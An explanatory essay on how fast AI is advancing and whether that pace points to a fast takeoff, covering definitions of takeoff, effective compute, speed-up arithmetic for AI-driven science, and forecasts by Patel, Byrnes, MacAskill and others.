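# How fast AI advances compared with other technologies, and whether that speed points to a fast takeoff

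## The argument from fast progress to fast takeoff

AI developers keep replacing the methods inside their leading systems, and the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls several-fold a year. Some researchers and forecasters see this speed as a sign that AI could soon begin to improve explosively, which they call a takeoff. Others see companies refining methods they already know and spending ever more on chips, data and staff. They disagree partly about the facts and partly because they use "takeoff" and "speed" to mean different things.

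### What counts as a fast takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. It starts with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do nearly all the mental work that people do, and ends with superintelligence, which does nearly all of it far better than any person. A fast takeoff lasts months or less, or at most about a year.

Writers define a fast takeoff differently. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it took minutes to days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries. The research group AI Impacts describes this as common usage. *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, defines fast as days or even hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra describes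 the classic fast view as the view that AI becomes unfathomably superhuman within months of automating its own research. A six-month takeoff would therefore be fast under the view Cotra describes but moderate under Bostrom's definition.

Other writers choose a different starting point. Tom Davidson, in a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, measures from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks (weighting each task by what people earned doing it in 2020) to when it could readily automate 100%. Davidson's median guess was that this would take three years, with a 10% chance of less than four months and a 10% chance of more than twenty years. Davidson also expected the next step, from AGI to superintelligence, to take less than a year. People usually call this forecast "gradual", but its last step is a fast takeoff in the sense defined above. The AI Futures Project's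 *AI Futures Model* (2025) measures from the full automation of coding to superintelligence.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% recently, so even a slow takeoff would feel very strange to live through. AI Impacts looked for historical cases that would fail this kind of test, where output doubled over some period without first doubling over a period four times as long, and found them only before 3000 BC.

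"Slow" is a poor word for gradual takeoff because it confuses how long a takeoff lasts with how smooth it is. Scott Alexander, writing about Davidson's report on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares gradual takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which has no sudden steps but is still very steep. The blogger Raemon argues in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* that if AI improves smoothly, middling systems start helping with AI research early, and superintelligence may arrive sooner than if it depended on one late breakthrough.

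### Training, scaling curves and effective compute

Most of the evidence about AI's speed concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. Developers train them in two main stages. In pretraining, a model repeatedly predicts what comes next in an enormous amount of text, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as math or coding problems and the procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

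The balance between the training stages has shifted. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, writes that companies mainly scaled up pretraining until 2024, when they began using reinforcement learning to teach models to write out long chains of reasoning. He says they had spent so little on this stage before that raising spending from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, such "reasoning systems" have improved most in mathematics, coding and science.

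Both stages use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into making a model, which researchers count in FLOP. A scaling curve shows how ability rises with training compute. In Amodei's invented example, which uses dollars instead of FLOP, a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Each further 20 percentage points requires a model that costs ten times as much.

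A better method shifts this curve. If it gets the same result with half the compute, 40% costs $5 million and 60% costs $50 million. The factor saved, here 2, is the improvement's compute multiplier. Amodei reports that leading companies often find multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes of about 2, and occasionally of about 10. Multipliers compound if the improvements don't interfere with each other. Two multipliers of 2 make 4, as do between seven and eight multipliers of 1.2, so a given total gain could come from a couple of good ideas or many small tweaks.

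Multiplying training compute by all the compute multipliers gained since some starting date gives effective compute. If a company uses 3 times the training compute it used last year, and its methods have meanwhile gained a compute multiplier of 4, its effective compute has grown 3 × 4 = 12 times. The new model should perform like one that the company had trained with the old methods and 12 times the operations. On Amodei's invented curve that is worth just under 22 points, about 12 from the better methods and nearly 10 from the extra compute. Davidson splits the second part again, since a company can get more operations by buying better chips or by spending more money:

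effective compute = software quality × operations per dollar × dollars spent

One weakness of this picture is that it assumes a better method saves the same factor of compute at every scale, so that the new curve runs parallel to the old one. The research group Epoch AI points out that the new curve may instead be steeper. For example, a method might save a factor of 2 in a small model and 10 in a large one. The benefit of such a scale-dependent improvement grows whenever a company buys more compute, even if nobody has a new idea. A second weakness is distillation, where developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. This makes an existing level of ability much cheaper to reach, but it doesn't give the company a model better than the best one it already has.

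### Four things people call speed

Algorithmic turnover, the most visible of them, is how quickly newer methods replace older ones in leading systems, regardless of how large the improvement is. The field's move from the LSTM, an older network design, to the transformer was turnover with a large benefit. Swapping one component for another that works about as well is also turnover, and a count of new methods would treat the two changes alike.

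Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Epoch AI estimates that this requirement falls several-fold a year, with very wide uncertainty. The term covers gains from better training data as well as better algorithms. Amodei says companies put the whole saving into training smarter models, rather than spending less, because smarter models are worth so much to them.

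Efficiency is only loosely linked to growth in ability. Ability can rise without better methods if companies spend more, and efficiency can improve without making the best models more capable, as with distillation. Ability also has no natural unit, so the same models can seem to be slowing down or advancing rapidly depending on the measure. Progress on a test scored from 0 to 100 has to flatten near the top, while the length of task a model can finish has no such ceiling.

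Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* separates capabilities takeoff from impact takeoff, which concerns AI's effect on the world, and notes that either could be faster. Regulation, safety concerns or a shortage of physical equipment could keep very capable systems out of the economy for decades. Or companies might adopt advanced systems with much less delay than earlier ones, so that the effects are concentrated at the end. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* describes a related case where AI improves gradually but is such a small part of the economy that it barely shows up in national accounts until shortly before it dominates them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI is currently spreading faster than many earlier technologies in some places and more slowly in others.

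### A high rate and a rising rate

Growth can be very fast without a takeoff. A quantity that grows tenfold every year is a thousand times larger after three years, but this is steady exponential growth, because the doubling time stays at 3.6 months. If AI progress followed this pattern, the year in which AI passed human level would bring the same tenfold gain as the year before.

Suppose each tenfold step takes half as long as the last, so that the first takes twelve months, the second six, and the third three. However many steps are added, the total never exceeds twenty-four months, so on paper the quantity becomes infinite within two years. No physical quantity can do that, so some limit would eventually slow the growth. Until then, the growth rate itself keeps rising. This is superexponential growth, which is what CeSIA means by fast takeoff.

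Even at a steady rate, AI could go from human level to far beyond it within a year if the distance were short. Davidson treats takeoff time as roughly distance divided by average speed. The best guess in the 2023 report was that fully automating cognitive tasks takes 10,000 times the effective compute of automating 20% of them, which would take four years at tenfold growth a year. That distance is a guess, and the takeoff time depends heavily on it. Davidson's median assumption was that AGI would need 10^36 FLOP with 2020 methods. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, lowering that to about 10^31 raises the chance of covering the distance in under a year from roughly 20% to about 40%.

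In the same model, Davidson's best-guess scenario takes about 12 years to cross the gap with human effort alone. The acceleration from AI doing a growing share of the research and of the wider economy's work cuts that to about 5 years.

It is harder to tell a high rate from a rising one in real data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of software tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. *METR Time Horizons* reports that estimated growth went from about 3.3-fold a year to about tenfold when METR looked only at recent models. The rate did rise, but it may have risen once, when reasoning models arrived, and then stayed at the new level. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* dates an acceleration to about that time, though one of its four measures shows none. A takeoff would require the rate to keep rising because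 of AI's own contribution to research.

### The argument, step by step

Bostrom's version of the argument did not depend on how fast AI had been moving. It starts from an equation, which *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, gives as follows:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system smarter. Bostrom expected optimization power to jump once AI reached human level, first because people would invest more and then because the AI would do most of the work, while recalcitrance stayed level or fell. The guide calls the middle of this argument its most controversial part, questioning why progress should explode before AI does most of the work or, failing that, why that point should be close.

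The equation also shows why past speed is hard to use as evidence, because speed depends only on the ratio of effort to difficulty. Modest effort on an easy problem can produce exactly the same curve as a vast budget spent on a hard one. If recent progress has been fast because the problems are easy, adding many AI researchers should speed it up greatly. But if it has been fast because the budget has grown many times over, the problems may be getting harder.

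The argument from today's pace to a fast takeoff runs through four steps.

1. **AI is advancing unusually fast.** Compared with what, and in which sense of speed? A rapid turnover of methods is weak evidence if other young technologies had it too, or if most of the new methods bring little gain.

2. **The speed comes from new ideas.** Some of it clearly comes from money, which buys more training compute. What has to be settled is how much the ideas add, and whether they would add as much if compute stopped growing. Scale-dependent improvements make that hard to work out, since the idea and the spending share the credit.

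3. **AI will soon supply the ideas.** Cotra and Piper, in *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, argue that a laboratory whose AI can fully replace its staff could multiply its workforce 100,000-fold and reach vastly superhuman systems in under a year. That depends on whether researchers are what the laboratory is short of. Alexander describes the sceptics' alternative, in which a few thousand AI researchers do everything that doesn't require a long training run or a new chip factory, and the rest sit idle. There is something to check already, too: if AI is doing a growing share of the research, the pace should be picking up.

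4. **So progress will run away.** Here the issue is whether each round of improvement makes the next one come sooner. Help from AI isn't enough by itself. The reading-group guide works through the case of Google making its search 10% faster. If Google's staff spend 0.5% of their working time searching, the company saves 0.05% of that time, and its next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. Even when AI does all of the research, new ideas may get harder to find faster than the added effort can make up for. Economists capture this in a single number, the returns to research, and with the stock of chips fixed, progress runs away only if that number is above 1.

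Someone can accept one step of the argument without accepting the others. They could agree that AI is moving faster than any earlier technology, and that ideas are the reason, but expect yearly gains to stay at tenfold. It is also possible to consider AI's record so far ordinary and still expect a fast takeoff, for Bostrom's reasons, once AI can do the research itself.

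## Claims that AI packs decades of progress into years

The boldest claims about AI's speed are ratios of time, such as fifty years of biology in five or a decade of research in a month. Each compares how long some work takes with AI to how long it would have taken without it, a baseline nobody can observe. The ratio also depends on whether it measures calendar time, hours of labour or number of results, and on how much it covers, from one stage of the work to a whole field. These choices can make the same event look like an 80-fold speed-up or a billion-fold one.

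### Three forecasts

The best-known claims are forecasts, and none of them rests on a measured speed-up of science. In the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, quoted in Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress*, Amodei predicts a "compressed 21st century" in biology and medicine, in which AI packs the next 50 to 100 years of biologists' progress into 5 to 10. That period begins only once "powerful AI" exists, which he likens to a country of geniuses. He later writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI could be as little as one or two years away, or considerably further.

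Amodei also gives an upper limit. Lockwood, in *From Machines of Loving Grace*, quotes him as open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one. Yet 1,000 years in 10 and 100 years in one are both 100 times the normal pace, so he doubts that science could reach that pace within the first year. On this view, even a very fast takeoff in AI would take a while to produce advances in medicine.

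In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) make a broader forecast of "a century in a decade". They argue that AI able to stand in for human researchers would probably bring a hundred years of technological progress, including scientific, engineering and other intellectual advances, in less than ten years. To illustrate this, they imagine the century after 1925 happening ten times as fast. People walk on the Moon in mid-1929, and the bombing of Hiroshima comes three months after the launch of the Manhattan Project.

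In *The Gentle Singularity*, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, considers what would follow if AI researchers could do "a decade's worth of research in a year, or a month". A decade in a month would be a 120-fold speed-up, but Altman presents this as a hypothetical and gives no date. The essay's closest thing to data is a remark that scientists say they are two or three times more productive than before AI. Fortune (2025) points out that Altman meant researchers using AI to build better AI, not yet fully automated self-improvement.

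AI researchers are split on whether anything like this will happen. Respondents to the survey *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) considered an argument that AI doing nearly all research would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave it roughly even odds of being broadly correct. The median respondent also gave a 20% chance of explosive progress within two years of AI outperforming people at every task, and an 80% chance within thirty years.

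### The arithmetic behind a century in a decade

Of the three forecasts, only MacAskill and Moorhouse's includes a worked model, which starts with the supply of AI research labour. They estimate that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of ability falls about tenfold a year, while the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold. Together these allow the number of AI workers to grow 25-fold each year. The number of human researchers grows by about 4% a year. A 25-fold rise is growth of 2,400%, which is 600 times 4%, so they describe AI research effort as growing 600 times faster than human effort.

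The second part of the model asks how much effort a century of progress would take. Ten times the researchers don't produce ten times the progress, because they duplicate each other's work, and because people find the easy ideas first. The paper uses an equation from growth economics:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here S is the number of researchers, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. The exponent λ, set at 0.75, allows for duplicated research, and β, set at 2.4, accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If the number of researchers grows 4% a year, the growth rate of technology settles at 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4 = 1.25% a year. In the model, "a century of progress" means only a hundred years of growth at that rate, after which the same labour and equipment produce about 3.5 times as much.

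For progress to go ten times as fast, research effort first has to jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. It then has to grow by 40% a year instead of 4% to keep up with the increasing difficulty. After ten years, it is 21.5 × 1.4^10, or about 620, times its starting level, an average of close to one doubling a year. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, AI effort grows fivefold a year once it matches human effort. Within a decade, this produces ten million times as much effort and more than 300 years of progress.

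Critics have objected to the growth figures. The comparison counts each year's better chips and software for AI researchers, but it doesn't count the faster computers and better tools that human researchers also get. The trends behind the 25-fold figure also depend on each other, so if algorithms stopped improving, companies would probably buy fewer chips. And many technologies improve very quickly at first and then slow down, as genome sequencing did.

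If these objections are right, the 25-fold figure is too high or won't last. The conclusion could still hold, because a century of progress in a decade only requires research effort to double each year. It depends more on two other assumptions. The first is that AI research effort will match human effort at all, which MacAskill and Moorhouse think likely within two decades. The second is that extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. In a footnote, they try a different equation, in which AI researchers run out of tasks to do in parallel and have to wait for sequential experiments. Increasing effort ten-million-fold then raises growth from 1.5% to 19.6% a year, about 13 times the current rate, before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. They concede that the case "no longer seems clear" under this equation.

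Their main answer to the problem of slow experiments is that overall progress is an average, so mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology could supply a century's worth even if medicine made no progress. But then the "century in a decade" could come true without any of the medical progress that Amodei forecasts.

### Proteins and crystals

AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. It has predicted more than 200 million structures, each of which could take a doctoral student years to determine in the laboratory. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has described AlphaFold as doing a billion years of PhD time in one year, which works out to five years for each of 200 million structures.

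MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that experimental methods would have needed 80 years and 300 billion research-hours to match what AlphaFold produced in one year. At 2,000 hours per working year, that is 150 million researcher-years, less than a sixth of Hassabis's figure. In calendar time, the speed-up is only 80-fold.

All these baselines assume that laboratories would otherwise have worked through the same list of proteins. Doing 300 billion hours of work over 80 years would take almost 1.9 million people working full time, equal to nearly a fifth of the world's ten million or so researchers. Nobody would have paid for that, so biologists would have worked out the structures they needed most and done without the rest. Most of the labour counted as saved would therefore never have been done.

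AlphaFold still saved an enormous amount of work on one step, predicting protein shapes, but a shape doesn't show everything a drug designer needs to know, such as how other molecules attach to the protein. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (2026), reports that drug discovery and experimental biology have seen nothing like the acceleration in mathematics. More acceleration may come later. Kohli, in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* (2026), describes AI as a way to overcome "root node" bottlenecks, the problems that hold up many others. Solving one of those could matter far more than the hours saved on it would suggest.

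GNoME is a weaker example. In 2023 Google DeepMind announced that this system had predicted 2.2 million new crystals, about 380,000 of them stable, and compared the result to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge. That comparison counts only predictions, and a predicted crystal becomes a material only after someone makes it and finds a use for it. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the predictions and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that in AI-driven science generally, testing remains slow and expensive, so new predictions don't automatically become scientific progress.

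### Navier–Stokes in 88 hours

Mathematical results are harder to dismiss because mathematics has no laboratory stage. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's agents proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up". Researchers had wondered for decades whether they could. According to *Openai Uses 10,000 Agents to Pursue Navier-Stokes Proof* (Cole, 2026), 10,000 agents ran for 88 hours and then spent 17 more on formal verification, in which a computer checks every step of the proof.

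The problem had been on the Millennium Prize list for 26 years, about 2,600 times as long as the 88 hours the agents took. But mathematicians hadn't worked on it full time for those 26 years, and 10,000 agents ran for the 88 hours. That comes to 880,000 agent-hours, or 440 working years at 2,000 hours each. Measured in labour, the project was very large, and it finished quickly because so much of the work ran in parallel. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026) describes the project as costly.

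It is also unclear when to start counting the time spent on the proof. The agents could draw on everything mathematicians had already published about the equations. Researchers at New York University and Anthropic also alleged that OpenAI had used leaked details of their work, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Says 10,000 AI Agents Solved $1M Maths Problem* (2026). OpenAI denies having seen that work. If the allegation is true, part of the approach had been worked out before the 88 hours began.

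Even so, the agents got from an open question to a checked answer, which AlphaFold and GNoME did not. Mathematics is therefore the best candidate for a whole field that AI is speeding up. One proof isn't enough to measure the speedup, which would require comparing how many problems of similar difficulty mathematicians solved each year before and after they began using AI.

### Milestones that came early

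Another kind of evidence compares AI's progress with earlier forecasts. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events, put the chance at 2.3%, and AI specialists at 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

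Milestones that arrive earlier than forecast are good evidence that AI moved faster than informed people expected. They are much weaker evidence that decades of progress were packed into years, because the baseline is a forecaster's guess. Suppose someone in 2022 expects a milestone in 2035, and it arrives in 2025. Thirteen years of expected progress have taken three. The pace may have risen, or it may have been steady and the forecaster too cautious.

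Whether a milestone looks early also depends on whose forecast it is compared with. Altman wrote in June 2025 that 2026 would likely bring systems that can "figure out novel insights", and by that forecast the Navier–Stokes proof was on time. People also tend to remember the milestones that came early, so a fair record would score every forecast a group made, including those where AI fell short.

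### When one step becomes free

Suppose a project takes ten months, and three of those go on a step that AI makes free. The project now takes seven months. Ten divided by seven is 1.43, so it runs about 1.4 times as fast, even though AI did its own step infinitely faster. If AI removes a share p of the work and the rest stays the same, then:

speed-up = 1 / (1 − p)

Amodei forecasts a tenfold speed-up, as do MacAskill and Moorhouse. To achieve that, AI would have to remove 90% of the time a project takes. Once AI has cut a step to almost no time, making it better at that step adds almost nothing to the speed-up.

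Scientists' own expectations are mostly closer to the 1.4-fold speed-up. A survey for OpenAI, part of Liao, Shan and Chatterji's *Science at the Frontier* (2026), asked 250 scientists to imagine an important discovery that would take ten years without AI. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026), 72% expected AI to save at least three years, a speed-up of 1.4 or more, but only 21.6% expected it to save at least seven, a speed-up of 3.3 or more. The respondents had applied for extra access to ChatGPT, so they were probably more enthusiastic than most scientists.

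Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) models how much more science a fixed budget could produce, and Radar Digital's *Anthropic: AI could expand scientific output by up to 16 times* (2026) reports the results. If current AI were widely adopted, output would roughly double in computing (a factor of 1.96) and statistics (2.02), but grow by a factor of only 1.41 in chemistry. If AI did everything except physical work, output would grow by a factor of 15 to 16 in some fields but only three to four in laboratory sciences, where researchers spend about 40% of their time on physical tasks. The simple formula (1 divided by 0.4) would give 2.5 for those sciences, but Anthropic's model makes further assumptions about costs and how tasks are divided. It also leaves out much of the cost of equipment and materials. All of these figures are modelled rather than observed.

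### Where the bottlenecks went

The best data on AI's effect in practice come from *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech. The 637 scientists surveyed in the US and UK reported that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average. In a 40-hour week, that means doing the same work in about 33 hours, a speed-up of about 1.2 times. The scientists put most of the saved time back into research.

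Much of the extra output is then delayed at later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection. About 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved towards these stages over the past two years. Some 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Such delays are expected when AI speeds up the generation of ideas but not the laboratory work needed to test them.

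Checking AI output also takes up some of the time it saves. Codreanu told Hall that 89% of those who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of that time on checking, and 46% spend more than a quarter. Checking means reviewing a proof or some code in mathematics or computer science, but in biology it can mean running the experiment, in which case the check is itself the bottleneck.

The survey relies on self-reports, and Codreanu and colleagues recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have over-represented frequent AI users. Codreanu also told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the study didn't look at the quality of the hypotheses in the backlog. If many of them are poor, a longer backlog doesn't mean that discoveries are waiting in it. But a sample tilted towards heavy users should, if anything, overstate how much AI helps, and even these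 scientists reported nothing close to a tenfold gain.

Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *New Pistoia Alliance survey shows just 1% of professionals report AI's value*, reports that only 1% of professionals surveyed by a life sciences nonprofit saw value from AI in the wet lab, where people handle chemicals and living material. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that the experiments people can automate are still mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder.

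AI might relieve the bottleneck by choosing better experiments. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) treats this as a selection problem: a scientific agent weighs how plausible an idea is, how much it would cost to test and how much uncertainty the result would remove. A laboratory that can run only ten experiments a month could learn more from them by choosing better ones, even if none ran faster. Codreanu is also optimistic about this. It is part of MacAskill and Moorhouse's case too, as they expect AI to spend the equivalent of millions of years of research labour designing and analysing the most useful experiments.

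AI may also help individual scientists without helping their field. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) found in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* that AI raises the impact of the scientists who use it but narrows the range of what science as a whole studies. Nearly half of respondents to the Codreanu survey said AI encourages safer, more incremental projects in their own work, though most also reported broader research agendas. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman compares AI to computers in the 1980s, which took more than a decade to affect productivity because organisations first had to change how they worked. If that comparison holds, AI could still produce large gains later even if they are small now.

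### Faster science and faster AI

A takeoff concerns AI's own progress, so AI's effects on other fields are only indirect evidence about it. AlphaFold would have been just as useful to biologists if AI had stopped improving the day after its release. AI could also improve tenfold every year while drug trials took as long as they do now. MacAskill and Moorhouse connect the two by using the growth of AI to predict the pace of technology in general.

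Some of these claims are about progress in AI itself. METR estimated that AI made two years' progress in one, and the program AlphaGo Zero mastered the game of Go after days of playing against itself. Altman's claim about a decade of progress in a month is also about AI itself, and it is the most relevant to takeoff.

AI research is closer to mathematics than to biology, because its experiments run on computers. Codreanu told Gamble that such fields can go from hypothesis to tested result entirely on computers, but are still limited by computing power, the cost of large simulations and the supply of good data and benchmarks. A long training run is an AI company's equivalent of a slow laboratory experiment. If waiting for training runs took up 30% of a project, an AI that did everything else instantly would speed the project up 3.3 times. To reach Altman's 120-fold speedup, the waiting would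 have to take up less than 1% of the project.

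## The case that the speed points to a fast takeoff

Two separate arguments lead from AI's speed to a fast takeoff. The first extrapolates from the work of human researchers, who already make AI methods several times more efficient each year. AI that does the same research much faster should make many years' worth of gains in one. In the second, a new kind of AI would displace language models and go from obscurity to superintelligence within about two years, whether or not AI helped with the research.

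### Many years of gains in one

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) described himself as "moderately bearish" about AI in the short term. Companies were teaching models one skill at a time, such as using a web browser or Excel. He thought this made little sense if a system that learned like a person was close.

Eleven months later, Patel expected superintelligence by 2030. He defines superintelligence as AI that matches or beats the best human experts in every field, which is a lower bar than doing nearly everything far better than any person. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he argues that AI will match the best humans at AI research within a couple of years, and possibly within months. Once AI has automated this research, he expects so much progress in a single year that superintelligence will soon follow. In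 a follow-up, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he compares that year's progress to the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-6, two OpenAI models released about six years apart.

Faster research alone would struggle to deliver that much, because computing power also grew greatly over those six years. In the earlier example, a company's training compute grows threefold a year and its better methods add a compute multiplier of 4 each year. Over six years, its effective compute grows 12^6 times, or about three million. If AI researchers found six years' worth of better methods in one year while training compute still only tripled, effective compute would grow 4^6 × 3 times, or about 12,300. That is a little under four years of progress at the old rate. To match all six years, the company would need nearly ten years' worth of better methods in one year.

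Patel also cites signs that AI is already speeding up its own development. METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was progressing on well-scoped tasks twice as fast as a year earlier. It attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research. The economic writer Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, at first endorsed METR's findings but has since become less comfortable with them. He thinks more computing power for experiments is a likely cause of the speed-up. If so, the trend is weaker evidence of what extra AI researchers could achieve.

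Other forecasters also expect very rapid progress. Paul Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Ege Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20%, and Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50% (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). These forecasts aren't independent evidence, since many people were reacting to the same METR report. Mowshowitz (2026, *Quickly, There's No Time*) thinks the move towards earlier dates is right but worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

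### Mathematics as a preview

AI's sudden improvement at mathematics did the most to change Patel's mind. By his account, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and could barely solve high-school competition problems in 2024. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and then they began solving open research problems. The Navier–Stokes proof followed in September 2026. An even more famous result came a week after Patel's essay appeared. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture closely tied to how prime numbers are distributed.

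The philosopher Toby Ord objects that AI is automating proof, while there is very little evidence that it can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do either. He also thinks these abilities matter less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand their subject and value a proof partly for the ideas it leads to. An AI company mainly wants a model that trains more cheaply or performs better, even if no one understands why.

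Alpöge's proof consists of 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, which independent mathematicians have confirmed with several checking programs. Romero reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026) that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true but not why. An AI company that found a way to lower pretraining loss could use it without understanding why it worked.

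Patel thinks many improvements in AI need only someone persistent enough to combine known ideas. His example is the transformer, published in 2017. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas argues that people could have invented it two years earlier. Many researchers had already recognised that attention, its central component, could carry information across long sequences and let more of the training run in parallel. If other useful combinations remain undiscovered, AI that can try thousands might find in weeks what would take people years.

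To search like this, AI needs a score that measures whether an idea worked. Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, argues that defining good scores is most of the job, because a system can raise a bad score without becoming more capable. Patel answers that pretraining loss already works as a score for one part of the job. For general ability, he suggests tests such as how fast a model masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model trained only on texts from before 1700 can work out general relativity. He also expects gains on one task to spread to others. The transformer's inventors wanted to improve machine translation, but their design also turned out to be good at generating text and images.

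Ideas in AI research can be harder to test than mathematical proofs. A computer can check even a very long proof, but an idea that helps a small model may not help a large one, and finding out can require one of the long training runs that already slow AI research down.

Patel's argument would look weaker if AI took over most of the research at a company and the company's models then improved no faster than before. It would also look weaker if the speed-up rose in step with the computing power available for experiments and hardly changed when companies added more AI researchers.

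The argument could also fail after AI research speeds up. Tadepalli points out that METR's findings concern only the automation of AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take longer often think the hard part comes afterwards, when AI has to learn work for which companies have little data. Patel concedes that GPT-6 beats GPT-3 at basically everything and can solve Millennium Prize problems, but can't do his video editing. A fair test would be whether a year of rapid improvement in pretraining loss and mathematics also brought rapid improvement in jobs like video editing.

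### A new approach that matures quickly

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how AI might come to work like the brain, argues for a fast takeoff on different grounds. In 2024 he noted that deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, had been a backwater only twelve years earlier. It now underlies all the leading AI systems. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) expects a new approach to replace language models in the same way, because he thinks no amount of refinement will get them to superintelligence.

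Byrnes's main evidence that a better approach exists is the human brain. The cortex, its outer layer, consists of about 100 million similar units, and he thinks they all run much the same learning algorithm. The instructions for building the brain have to fit in the human genome, which is fairly small. Yet this design, without modification, was enough for people to invent farming, science and computers. He concludes that there is a fairly simple "core of intelligence" that nobody has found yet.

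Byrnes guesses that, once the new approach does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence will take between zero and 30 person-years of research. In *AI 2027*, a scenario built around language models, the same progress takes millions of person-years. Byrnes expects the new AI to need so little computing power that someone could train it on roughly one consumer gaming chip. He thinks going from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence will take two years or less, and might happen in a single training run. That period starts well before human-level AI, so the takeoff itself would be shorter. In 2025, he guessed that the breakthrough was probably 5 to 25 years away.

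AI's record matters to this argument because it bears on how quickly researchers get the best out of a method. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, describes two schools of thought. According to one, which he loosely associates with Christiano, people working on a machine learning task soon get close to the ceiling, the best efficiency possible with their data and hardware. According to the other, there are so many improvements that finding them all takes thousands of person-years, and together they raise efficiency by orders of magnitude.

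Suppose the first working version of a new method is 1,000 times less efficient than the best possible version. If researchers improve it threefold a year, closing the gap takes more than six years, and everyone can watch it happen. If they find most of the improvements within a few months, the method is close to peak efficiency almost as soon as it works. Byrnes thinks language models have mostly followed the quicker pattern. He estimates that, apart from the transformer and good settings for training it, changes to the core learning algorithm have improved training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. He takes these small later gains as a sign that the next method will also mature quickly.

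Byrnes also has to argue that the new method's ceiling is far above human level, because a method could reach its ceiling quickly and that ceiling could still be low. He points out that developers could give a brain-like system more neurons, run it faster and let its copies share what they learn. He also can't see what would stall a system that had already reached human level by learning for itself.

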